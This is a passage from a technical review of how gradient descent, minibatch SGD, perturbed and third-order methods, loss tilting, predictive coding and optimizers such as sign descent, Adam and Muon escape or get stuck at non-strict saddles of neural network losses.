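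No one seems to have proved a polynomial bound on the time perturbed gradient descent takes to escape non-strict saddles. Ubl and colleagues noted in 2022 that the noisy methods they reviewed had proofs only for strict saddles. Anandkumar and Ge had already shown that finding a fourth-order local minimum is NP-hard, so a guarantee of polynomial-time escape for all smooth functions is very unlikely. A guarantee for particular saddles, such as those of deep linear networks, is still possible.

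### What experiments have tested

Experiments support the power law for a single displacement. Starting from small random weights amounts to a random displacement from the saddle where those weights are zero. Rawal and DeWeese varied the size of the initial weights in their tanh experiments, so they also measured how the escape time depends on the size of the displacement.

Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz tested a displacement more directly in their five-layer linear network, but they used only one relative noise size and applied the noise once, at the start.

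Continuing noise of equal strength in all directions is still largely untested at the non-strict saddles of networks. An experiment could start at a saddle of known degree, vary D and the network's width separately, and measure the escape time. If the one-dimensional calculation holds, reducing D by a factor of 100 at a saddle with k = 4 should make escape take ten times as long. If the curvature in the other directions matters more, the escape time could instead fall as D decreases.

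## Does minibatch noise do the same job?

Minibatch noise is often a poor substitute for a random displacement. It comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples, and at many saddles of neural networks all of those gradients are zero, so the noise is zero too. Near some saddles, the noise pulls the parameters toward the saddle.

### Noise that depends on the parameters

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a batch of B examples:

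θ_new = θ − (η/B) × (sum of ∇ℓᵢ(θ) over the batch)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The minibatch noise is the difference between the batch's average gradient and ∇L(θ). Its size and direction change with θ, whereas perturbed gradient descent draws its displacement from the same distribution at every θ.

Take a network with two weight layers and no biases, f = W₂σ(W₁a), where σ(0) = 0. For a single example with error e = f − b, the gradients of the squared loss are

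- for W₂: e σ(W₁a)ᵀ
- for W₁: (W₂ᵀe, with each entry multiplied by σ′ at that hidden unit) aᵀ

If all the weights are zero, both gradients are zero for every example, so stochastic gradient descent never leaves this point, whichever batches it uses. The same holds with more layers, because each layer's gradient contains the other layers' weights as factors. A small random displacement makes the weights nonzero, and training can begin.

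With two layers, this saddle is usually strict, so even a negative Hessian eigenvalue does not lead to escape if the noise vanishes. The theorem of Mertikopoulos and colleagues on avoiding strict saddles does not apply because it requires noise in every direction.

Minibatch noise can be present at a saddle without helping stochastic gradient descent escape it. At point A of the deep linear network discussed earlier, individual examples have nonzero gradients, so stochastic gradient descent moves. But all the weights into and out of the second unit in each hidden layer are zero, and their gradients are zero for every example. These weights therefore stay at zero, so the product of the matrices has rank at most 1 and the loss never falls below 0.5.

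### Noise along negative curvature

Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2018), in *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients*, asked when minibatch noise can replace artificial noise. Let v be the unit eigenvector of the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at θ. They assume that for some fixed γ > 0 and every θ,

average over the examples of (v·∇ℓᵢ(θ))² > γ

The condition allows the noise to vanish in other directions. When it holds, and the losses are smooth with bounded gradients, gradient descent that occasionally takes a single-example step as its perturbation provably finds an approximate second-order stationary point in about 1/ε² steps. Stochastic gradient descent that periodically enlarges its step size provably does so in about 1/ε¹⁰ steps. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters.

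For a simple classifier with loss φ(θ·z), where z is a data vector of length at most 1, they also derive how strong the noise must be. Suppose that |φ″| is at most c|φ′|. The eigenvalue λ belonging to v is the average of φ″(θ·z)(z·v)², so |λ| is at most c times the average of |φ′(θ·z)(z·v)|. The quantity inside the last average is |v·∇ℓᵢ|, and an average never exceeds the root mean square. Therefore

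average of (v·∇ℓᵢ)² ≥ (λ/c)²

With c = 1, the right-hand side is 1 for λ = −1 and 0.0001 for λ = −0.01. A non-strict saddle has no negative λ, so the bound gives no guarantee there. The two theorems don't help either, since they guarantee only a second-order stationary point, and a non-strict saddle already is one.

Daneshmand and colleagues then measured the gradients of networks on MNIST at 30 random settings of the weights. The component along the direction of most negative curvature stayed substantial as the networks became wider and deeper, while the same component of isotropic noise fell in proportion to 1/d. This is good evidence about the direction of minibatch noise at ordinary points, but we can infer little from it about the strength of the noise near a saddle, because they normalised all the vectors before comparing them. At the all-zero point of a network without biases, the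 condition fails.

### How noise can pull parameters in

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, consider a model with one parameter w and loss (h/2)w², where h is 1 or −2 with equal probability for each training example. The average curvature is −0.5, so w = 0 is a maximum, and full-batch gradient descent moves away from it.

With a learning rate η of 0.8 and one example per step, each step multiplies w by 1 − ηh, which is either 0.2 or 2.6. The average factor is 1.4, so the average of w over many runs grows by 40 per cent per step. But a long run contains about as many factors of 0.2 as of 2.6, and each pair multiplies w by 0.52. In a typical run, w therefore shrinks towards the maximum, while in a few increasingly rare runs it grows so large that the average keeps rising. In a simulation of 2,000 runs, the parameters converged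 to the maximum. This happens for learning rates between 0.5 and about 1.28, because the noise is too weak at lower rates and the steps overshoot at higher ones.

In general, w converges to zero in probability if the average of ln|1 − ηh| is negative. For small η this means approximately

η > −2 × (average of h)/(average of h²)

Larger batches reduce the average of h² and so raise the threshold.

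Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend this to networks. They call a saddle Type-I if gradient noise remains there and Type-II if it vanishes, though their formal definition of Type-II requires the noise to vanish only in directions of zero or negative curvature. They prove that, for networks of any depth whose activation is roughly linear near zero, the point where all parameters are zero is a Type-II saddle unless it is a local minimum. The proof allows biases in every layer except the output layer.

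Near a Type-II saddle, each step multiplies the displacement from the saddle by approximately I − ηĤ, where η is the learning rate and Ĥ is the Hessian of the batch's loss. The Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average change per step in the logarithm of the distance from the saddle. If it is negative, the saddle is "probabilistically stable", meaning that in this linear approximation the probability of being further away than any fixed distance tends to zero. If it is positive, the saddle repels. In a ReLU network, training runs began to leave a Type-I saddle immediately but left a Type-II saddle only after a delay.

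### What this means at non-strict saddles

This theory assumes a nonzero exponent, so the Hessians of individual examples determine the outcome. The calculations below apply the theory to two non-strict saddles from earlier sections and give opposite results.

The first is the tanh neuron f = v tanh(wa) with Gaussian input a and desired output b = a³ − 3a. Near the origin, the loss on one example changes by about −cvw, where c = ab. The average of c is zero, so the average Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. But the average of c² is 42, so individual examples have curvature of both signs. A gradient step on one example with learning rate η multiplies v + w by 1 + ηc and v − w by 1 − ηc. For any sufficiently small η, the average logarithm of each factor is about −21η², so single-example noise pulls the parameters into this saddle.

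The second is a chain of N weights, all equal to a small positive w. One example changes w to approximately

w(1 + ηcw^(N−2))

With N = 2, this is multiplicative noise as before. With N of 3 or more, both the gradient and its noise shrink as w^(N−1), and the Hessian of every example is zero at the origin. Suppose that c has average 0.1 and mean square 1, and that η = 0.1. For N = 2, the noise cancels about half of the growth in ln w. For N = 3 and w = 0.01, it cancels only 0.5 per cent. Very close to such a saddle, escape takes about as long with minibatches as with full batches, because minibatch noise, unlike isotropic noise, fades there.

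Rawal and DeWeese's tests agree with this, since their escape law also held for stochastic gradient descent. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible result in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. In a network with L layers, for a component of size w in the product of the matrices, the drift from the gradient and the standard deviation of the noise both scale as w^(2(L−1)/L). The derivation assumes that the layers are balanced and the components evolve separately. In their experiments, stochastic gradient descent learned the components in the same order as gradient descent, from largest to smallest, but more slowly. Their continuous-time model of the noise underestimated the delay. It took 30 units of time to learn all the components, while actual stochastic gradient descent took 200.

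One experiment did end at a non-strict saddle. Ziyin and colleagues in 2021 trained f = w₂(w₁a)² on the input 1, with the desired output −1 or 2 at random. The average loss is

2.5 − w₂w₁² + (w₂w₁²)²

so the origin is a non-strict saddle with degree of descent 3. At a learning rate of 0.001, the parameters settled in the valley of global minima, where the loss is 2.25. At 0.1, they report that all 1,000 runs converged to the origin, although the runs had started well away from it.

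The theory of linear multiplication does not explain this, because both examples have a zero Hessian at the origin, but it does explain attraction to the nearby strict saddles with w₁ = 0 and positive w₂. At a learning rate of 0.1, the noise makes these saddles attractive when w₂ is between 1.25 and about 3.2. At 0.001, the range begins at 125. The points with w₁ = 0 and negative w₂ are local minima. All these points have loss 2.5, so the final loss doesn't distinguish them.

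### Collapse to simpler networks

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, study whole sets of parameters that stochastic gradient descent cannot leave, which they call invariant sets. In one kind, a neuron has only zero weights and a zero bias. In another, two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights. Both kinds amount to a smaller network inside the larger one. In one dimension, such a set at θ = 0 attracts the parameters if

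L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

where D(θ) is the strength of the noise, which is proportional to η/B. The noise can therefore overcome a limited amount of negative curvature, and where the curvature is zero, any noise with D″(0) > 0 is enough.

In experiments on two image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, GELU replaced ReLU. After 100,000 steps or more, many layers contained large groups of nearly identical neurons. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. Staying longer at a rate of 0.1 before dropping to 0.01 also left fewer, and it improved the final test accuracy, so getting stuck near a simpler network can be useful.

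These results only partly fit the theory. If η/B alone controlled the effect, smaller batches should act like higher learning rates, but Chen and colleagues found that batch size changed the number of independent neurons in complicated ways. The experiments also don't establish whether the networks were near strict saddles, non-strict saddles or minima.

Whether noise can trap the parameters also depends on how many directions lead away from the set. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, calculate that noise of equal strength in all these directions can trap the parameters by itself only if there is one such direction. If there are more, trapping also requires an inward slope or weight decay (shrinking all the weights slightly at each step). Real minibatch noise is far from equal in all directions, so this result does not rule out trapping in large networks,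 but the one-dimensional formula can overestimate it.

Even without a strong pull, minibatch training can miss the escape direction. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies two ReLU neurons trained on two tasks in sequence. The first task, with weight decay, makes the neurons nearly parallel, and separating them lowers the loss on the second. Only inputs that activate one neuron but not the other push them apart. If the angle between the neurons is δ, these inputs make up a fraction δ/π of the data. All other inputs, together with weight decay, bring the neurons closer on average.

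In one example, the first task lasted 400 units of time with a weight decay of 0.05, which shrank the angle by a factor of about e²⁰, or 500 million. Full-batch gradient descent then separated the neurons after about 34 units. In four runs with batches of 16 and a step size of 0.001, no batch contained a useful input, and the neurons stayed stuck. Zhao and colleagues prove that for step size η, the wait after a long enough first task is exponential in 1/η with high probability. If the first task's length is fixed, minibatch training escapes if the step size is small enough.

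### Does ordinary training avoid the problem?

Starting from random weights, away from the saddle, does not always keep a network out of it. Chen and colleagues tested this with image classifiers, and in 2024 Ziyin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from ordinary random weights, for 100,000 steps with batches of 32 and no momentum. They made the gradient noise unusually strong by randomly corrupting some of the labels. With enough noise and a high enough learning rate, the network collapsed to a low-rank state, and larger batches let it escape. Biases, normalisation and momentum might also help real networks avoid the saddle, but researchers have tested these less thoroughly than the starting point.

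Biases can restore some of the missing noise. At the saddles described earlier where the network has biases but all its weight matrices are zero, stochastic gradient descent moves only the output bias if the hidden biases are also zero. If the hidden units instead output nonzero constants, the first step changes the last weight matrix, the second changes the matrix below it, and so on down to the first layer. Minibatch noise can then start an escape that is impossible without biases. None of the experiments above isolates this effect or measures how long the escape takes.

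For momentum and Adam, the evidence depends on whether the network is exactly on an invariant set. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) enlarged trained networks by copying their neurons, then continued training. The copies stayed identical under stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and the theory predicts the same for momentum. In fully connected networks, adding Gaussian noise at 1 per cent of the gradient's size to a single gradient step started to separate the copies. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also separated them. Vision transformers left the set after a small perturbation but did not move far from it. Joudaki and colleagues also report that architectural changes such as normalisation can make these sets less stable.

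The results for Adam are mixed near a saddle, rather than exactly on it. In the one-parameter example of 2021, with the average curvature reduced to −0.05, Adam converged to the maximum without momentum but not with it. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, converged there with or without momentum. The two-layer networks of 2024 collapsed to low rank under Adam at similar learning rates and noise levels as under stochastic gradient descent.

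## What else can get past a non-strict saddle?

Other ways to get past a non-strict saddle include using third derivatives, tilting the loss, changing the network or its starting weights, and using an optimizer whose steps do not shrink with the gradient. Each works at some non-strict saddles, but none is guaranteed to escape all of them quickly. Weight decay, which many practitioners use by default, can make escape harder. The worked examples on simple functions and chains of weights are illustrative calculations, not published results.

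### Using third derivatives

Anandkumar and Ge designed an algorithm that converges only to third-order local minima, points near which the loss falls no faster than the fourth power of the distance. They assume that the Hessian is ρ-Lipschitz and the third derivative ρ₃-Lipschitz. With d parameters, and a number Q of order d^1.5, each round goes as follows:

1. **Cubic-regularized step.** From θ, the algorithm moves to the point z that minimises L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·(z − θ) + ½(z − θ)ᵀH(θ)(z − θ) + (ρ/6)‖z − θ‖³.
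2. **Search for a subspace.** It sorts the eigenvectors of the Hessian at z by eigenvalue and looks at the subspace of the lowest one, the lowest two, and so on up to all d. In each subspace it computes T, the root of the sum of squares of the third derivative's entries. It keeps the largest subspace in which no eigenvalue exceeds T²/(12ρ₃Q²).
3. **Third-order step.** If T is large enough compared with the cube root of the gradient norm, it draws random unit vectors u in this subspace until the third derivative along u has size at least T/Q. This takes at most two draws on average. It then moves a distance T/(ρ₃Q) along u or −u, whichever makes the cubic term negative.

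The first step, from Yurii Nesterov and Boris Polyak, minimises a quadratic approximation of the loss plus a cubic term. The cubic term is at least as large as the approximation's largest possible error, so the sum never lies below the true loss. Minimising the sum takes polynomial time. The step makes progress when the gradient is large or the curvature is clearly negative.

The other two steps handle the remaining cases. Over a distance s along the chosen direction, the cubic term lowers the loss by at least s³T/(6Q). Anandkumar and Ge chose the thresholds so that the gradient, the positive curvature and the fourth-order error can each cancel at most a quarter of this decrease. At least a quarter remains, so the loss drops by at least T⁴/(24ρ₃³Q⁴).

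On x³ + y², the cubic-regularized step alone does not escape the saddle. If a run starts on the trapped side of the x-axis with ρ = 6, each step multiplies x by about 0.59, so the run converges to the saddle faster than gradient descent does. Adding the third-order step lets it escape. With ρ₃ = 6 and Q = 1 (which is enough in a one-dimensional subspace), a run at x = 0.01 first moves to 0.0059. The curvature along the x-axis is then 0.035, well below the limit of 0.5, so the algorithm moves a distance of 1 along the axis to x = −0.994, far down the other side.

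If the run stays in a bounded region, every point it converges to passes the third-order test from the first section. This excludes the saddle of x³ + y², the monkey saddle, and the origin of the three-weight chain. It doesn't exclude the saddle of x²y + y² or the origin of the four-weight chain, where the third derivative provides no descent direction. The algorithm therefore handles saddles with degree of descent k = 3, but no higher.

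Even this takes a lot of computation. The third derivative of a loss with a million parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, and the guaranteed drop per step shrinks like 1/d⁶. The bound on T after t rounds shrinks only like t^(−2/9), so halving it takes about 23 times as many rounds. The algorithm can also leave a true minimum. Anandkumar and Ge give the example x² − 100x³ + x⁴, where it can helpfully jump out of the shallow minimum at zero and find the global one.

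### Why the next order is hard

No similar algorithm is likely to exist for fourth-order local minima. Anandkumar and Ge prove that finding such a minimum is NP-hard, even for an infinitely differentiable function with bounded derivatives and a global minimum inside the unit ball.

The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard. Given a polynomial q in which every term has degree four, decide whether q is ever negative. After scaling q so that its coefficients are small, Anandkumar and Ge form the function

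g(x) = q(x) + ‖x‖⁶

Along a unit vector u, g(tu) = q(u)t⁴ + t⁶. If q is never negative, g rises along every ray, and the origin is its only fourth-order local minimum. If q(u) is negative for some u, g falls like t⁴ along that ray. A function can fall by at most order t⁵ near a fourth-order local minimum, so the origin is not one. Any other critical point must lie along a ray where q is negative, because g has positive slope along every other ray.

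An algorithm that finds a fourth-order local minimum of g can therefore be used to answer the original question. If it returns the origin, q is never negative, and if it returns any other point, q is negative there. A fast algorithm for finding such a minimum would thus give a fast algorithm for deciding whether q is ever negative.

The theorem concerns the worst case. The hard polynomials encode combinatorial puzzles, such as finding a large set of points in a graph with no links between them. In contrast, at the origin of a four-weight chain, the lowest-order term is −w₁w₂w₃w₄, and half of all directions lead down, so random sampling easily finds one. The theorem leaves open whether the losses of practical networks also contain hard cases. Training can also reach a good solution without meeting any saddle of this kind.

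### Tilting the loss

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to add a linear term to the loss. John Milnor proved in 1965 that for almost every vector l, every critical point of L(θ) + l·θ has an invertible Hessian, so the function has no non-strict saddles. Ubl and colleagues turned this result into a first-order method.

But a tilt in the wrong direction creates a local minimum. For positive δ, the function x³ + y² + δx has slope 3x² + δ along x, so it has no critical points and every run passes the place where the saddle was. With the opposite tilt, x³ + y² − δx has a strict saddle at x = −√(δ/3) and a local minimum at x = √(δ/3). If δ = 0.0003, the minimum is at x = 0.01, and the trapped region grows from x > 0 to x > −0.01. A random tilt would therefore do harm half the time. A fixed tilt cannot always work either. Ubl and colleagues give a function with two non-strict saddles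 that require opposite tilts.

Their method chooses the tilt locally. When the gradient norm falls below a threshold, it records the current gradient g₀, makes one small random displacement, and then follows ∇L + g₀ instead of ∇L until the gradient norm rises above the threshold again. In effect, the added term keeps pushing the parameters in the direction they were moving when g₀ was recorded.

This gives the right sign on x³ + y², because the recorded gradient along x is 3x₀², which is positive whichever side the run comes from. A run that enters at x = 0.01 reaches −0.01 in a time of about 52, whereas plain gradient flow never crosses x = 0.

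The guarantee requires that the low-gradient regions around separate sets of critical points do not touch, and that the tilt does not create a new critical point in the region unless the Hessian there has a negative eigenvalue. The second condition is meant to exclude false minima. Taken literally, it fails at every non-strict saddle, because the gradient at the saddle is zero and a tilt of zero leaves the saddle where it is. On x³ + y² it also fails along the line x = 0. The conclusion still holds for this function if we exclude these points, because a random start enters the region at one of them with probability zero.

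At x²y + y², the failure is more serious. If the threshold is 0.02 and a run enters from below the valley floor, at (0.01, −0.01), the tilt creates a local minimum near (0.0101, 0.0099), where the run settles. The gradient norm of the original loss never rises above 0.02, so the method never removes the tilt. A run that enters from above does better, because the tilt pushes y to about −0.01, where the curvature along x is negative.

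The origin of a chain of weights is easier to get past. With three weights, all nonzero on entry, the tilt leaves no critical point nearby. With four, the tilt creates a critical point at the mirror image of the entry point, but the Hessian there has a negative eigenvalue.

When both conditions hold, Ubl and colleagues prove that the method almost always leaves the region in a finite number of steps, but they give no bound on that number. Their experiments use functions of two variables, not networks. In one, a ring of non-strict saddles surrounds the minimum. Gradient descent started outside the ring got stuck there, while the tilted version reached the minimum with a small error. The error arises because the tilt also acts near true minima. This error is at most the threshold squared divided by 2μ, where μ is the smallest curvature around the minimum.

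### Weight decay can create a trap

A penalty on the squared weights turns the origin of a chain of three or more weights into a local minimum.

How far its basin reaches depends on depth. If all N weights equal w and the penalty is α/2 times the sum of their squares, gradient flow gives

dw/dt = w^(N−1)(1 − w^N) − αw

For small w, this is negative when w is below about α^(1/(N−2)). Equal weights smaller than that shrink to zero.

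| Weights in the chain | Basin edge for α = 0.0001 | Basin edge for α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

With three weights, the basin extends only to about α, so a typical small penalty traps only weights that start extremely small. With twelve weights, the same penalty can also trap weights that start at an ordinary size.

Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, prove that the origin is a local minimum for linear networks of any width with at least two hidden layers and one output, including networks with random noise in their hidden units. With one hidden layer, the origin is either a saddle or the global minimum, so this bad minimum does not arise. They also show that, in a network of width m, the weights of any useful solution must have a scale of at least

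(1/m)(α/Γ)^(1/(N−2))

where Γ is again the length of the average of the desired output times the input. The exponent is the same as for the chain. A weak correlation between input and target raises this scale, and Ziyin and colleagues warn that on such tasks a standard random start can lie inside the bad basin.

They also trained ResNet-18, a residual network for images, on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay. At some point its performance fell to that of a model that has learned nothing, as the theory predicts for a deep linear network. A linear regressor's performance never fell that far. The comparison fits the theory, but strong enough regularization can also make learning nothing the global minimum. Performance alone doesn't show whether the network reached that global minimum or a bad local one.

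### Starting elsewhere, or changing the network

The simplest remedy is to start far from the saddle. Rawal and DeWeese showed that the length of the first plateau depends on how many layers start small, so it is enough to give all but one or two layers weights of ordinary size. But small initial weights can be useful because they favour low-rank solutions, which sometimes generalise better.

Orvieto, Kohler and colleagues (2021) report in *Vanishing Curvature and the Power of Adaptive Methods* that standard random initialization cannot prevent vanishing gradients in deep networks when width grows more slowly than depth. The Hessian's eigenvalues vanish too, so training begins on a flat plateau that resembles the surroundings of a saddle.

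Widening the layers helps, at least in linear networks. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz observed that gradient descent encounters no non-strict saddles in the very wide linear networks covered by Du and Hu's convergence proof.

Residual connections move the saddle instead. In a chain where each layer adds its input to its output, the product becomes

(1 + w₁)(1 + w₂)⋯(1 + w_N)

When all the weights are zero, this product is 1, and the gradient is nonzero unless the target is also 1. The non-strict saddles now lie where at least three weights equal −1, far from a small initialization. Weight decay now helps instead of hindering, because it pulls the weights towards zero, away from −1, and supplies a gradient at the old saddle.

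This shift does not remove every obstacle. If the target is −1, the product has to pass through zero, and training can slow down there as it did in Shamir's chains that started near 1. Nonlinear residual blocks can also have non-strict saddles, such as the one described earlier where a block's weights are zero and the rest of the network already fits the best linear function. Orvieto and colleagues suggest that escaping flat starting regions helps explain why residual connections and normalization layers work. That is plausible, but an experiment that started networks with and without these features at saddles of known degree would be stronger evidence.

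### Predictive coding

Innocenti and colleagues study predictive coding, a training method that changes the function being minimised. Each hidden layer has activities z_ℓ that can differ from the layer's ordinary output. The method fixes the input and the desired output, then adjusts the activities to minimise an energy, which is half the sum of the squared differences between z_ℓ and W_ℓz_{ℓ−1} over all layers. It updates the weights only after this minimisation.

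For deep linear networks, they calculate the energy that remains once the activities have settled. For a chain of single weights it equals

½(w₁w₂⋯w_N − 1)² / (1 + w_N² + (w_Nw_{N−1})² + … + (w_N⋯w₂)²)

The numerator is the usual loss. Near the origin of a chain of three or more weights, the whole expression is about ½ − ½w_N², so its curvature along the last weight is −1 at any depth, while the usual loss has no curvature there. When w_N is nonzero, the activity below it can shift to reduce the output error, which lowers the energy even though the network still outputs zero. Once w_N has grown, the same happens for w_{N−1}, and so on down the chain.

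Innocenti and colleagues prove that the origin is a strict saddle of this energy for linear networks of any depth and width. They prove the same for every point where the last weight matrix and the product of all the others are both zero. Many of these points are non-strict saddles of the usual loss. Innocenti and colleagues conjecture that all the saddles of the energy are strict, but their proofs do not cover saddles where the network has already learned some components.

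They compared predictive coding with ordinary backpropagation, using stochastic gradient descent with the same learning rate for both. The networks started near the origin, with weights of scale 0.005, and included linear and nonlinear networks with five fully connected layers, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Predictive coding left the origin much sooner in every case. In a further test, modelled on the rank-3 experiment of Jacot and colleagues, they started predictive coding near each of the saddles that backpropagation visits. It left each saddle quickly, which supports the conjecture.

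These comparisons count weight updates but not the computation needed to settle the activities. The strictness proofs assume that the activities have settled completely, which takes more iterations in deeper networks, where the usual saddle is also hardest to escape. This extra work within each update offsets some of the time saved. For chains, Innocenti and colleagues also find that the energy's global minima are flatter than those of the loss, which could slow the end of training.

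### Optimizers that ignore the size of the gradient

Gradient descent is slow near a flat saddle because its steps shrink with the gradient. Sign descent avoids this by moving every parameter a fixed distance η, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. On a chain of four weights that all start at 0.001, sign descent with η = 0.001 gets close to the minimum in about 1,000 steps, and this number doesn't change with depth. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 takes about 50 million steps on the same chain.

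Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, study a family of methods between these two. Each parameter moves at a speed equal to its gradient's size raised to the power q − 1, so q = 2 is gradient flow and q = 1 is sign descent. For N equal small weights, the product x of the weights grows at a rate proportional to

x^(q(N−1)/N)

The escape time follows a power law in the starting value if the exponent is above 1, and is logarithmic if the exponent equals 1. If the exponent is below 1, the escape time stays bounded however close to zero the weights start. Sign descent has an exponent below 1 at every depth, while gradient flow has an exponent above 1 for networks with three or more layers.

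Sign descent also gets past x³ + y². The slope along x is positive on both sides of the saddle, so x keeps falling by η per step and crosses zero, unless it lands exactly on zero. Sign descent has more trouble with the narrow valley of x²y + y². With η = 0.001, a run that reaches (0.02, 0.0005) alternates forever between that point and (0.019, −0.0005), because each step in y crosses the valley floor. Smaller steps, or averaging successive gradients, would damp this oscillation.

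Jacobs and colleagues use sign descent as a stand-in for Adam. In their fine-tuning experiments on image and language models, Adam escaped saddles that stochastic gradient descent with a small learning rate did not escape. This is useful evidence from realistic networks, but it doesn't establish whether those saddles were strict.

Muon, a newer optimizer for large models, applies the same idea to whole matrices. It splits the gradient of a weight matrix into singular directions and gives them all the same strength. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, find that this removes the series of plateaus when a product of two matrices is trained to fit a target. Once the matrices have aligned, every useful singular value grows by η per step. They support this with calculations and experiments rather than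 full proofs.

Their problem has only two factors, so the origin is a strict saddle. But the mechanism does not depend on curvature, so it should carry over to aligned networks with more layers. They also describe a trap in which two weights that start at (−0.01, 0.01) with a step of 0.02 jump to (0.01, −0.01) and back forever. Making the step smaller relative to the initial weights makes this much less likely.

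Long, Gu and Xie (2026), in *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon*, derive an escape time for Muon that does not grow with the number of parameters, but their result does not help with non-strict saddles. They motivate it with extremely flat saddles, yet assume that negative curvature −λ drives the gradient. Their bound on the first phase of the escape is proportional to 1/λ, up to a logarithm, so it becomes infinite at a non-strict saddle, where λ = 0.

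Minibatch noise weakens Muon's advantage. If the noise in a gradient is much larger than its average g, the average of the sign is roughly proportional to g, and the size of the gradient matters again. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show this for deep linear networks. In their model, a component x of the product with target value x* grows as

dx/dt = x^(1−1/N)(x* − x)

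Larger components are again learned first, as under gradient descent. But the exponent is below 1, so the escape time still remains bounded near zero. This is because the small weights multiply both the signal and the noise, and taking the sign cancels the common factor. If the noise in every weight's gradient had a fixed size instead, the average step would shrink with the gradient.

In Jacobs and Burkholz's reconstruction experiments, small batches made Muon learn components one at a time, with longer delays than the model predicts. They suspect the difference arises because real minibatch noise is concentrated in a few directions. In vision and language models, smaller batches led to lower-rank representations. None of these experiments isolates a non-strict saddle.

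The most direct test of an adaptive optimizer is by Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, in which Adam usually needed many more epochs to leave non-strict saddles than strict ones. Sign descent on a chain would suggest a smaller gap. The observed gap may be larger because Adam rescales each parameter separately, while each parameter in a matrix contributes to several components. Noise from the components already learned can then dominate the rescaling and leave the missing components with very small steps.
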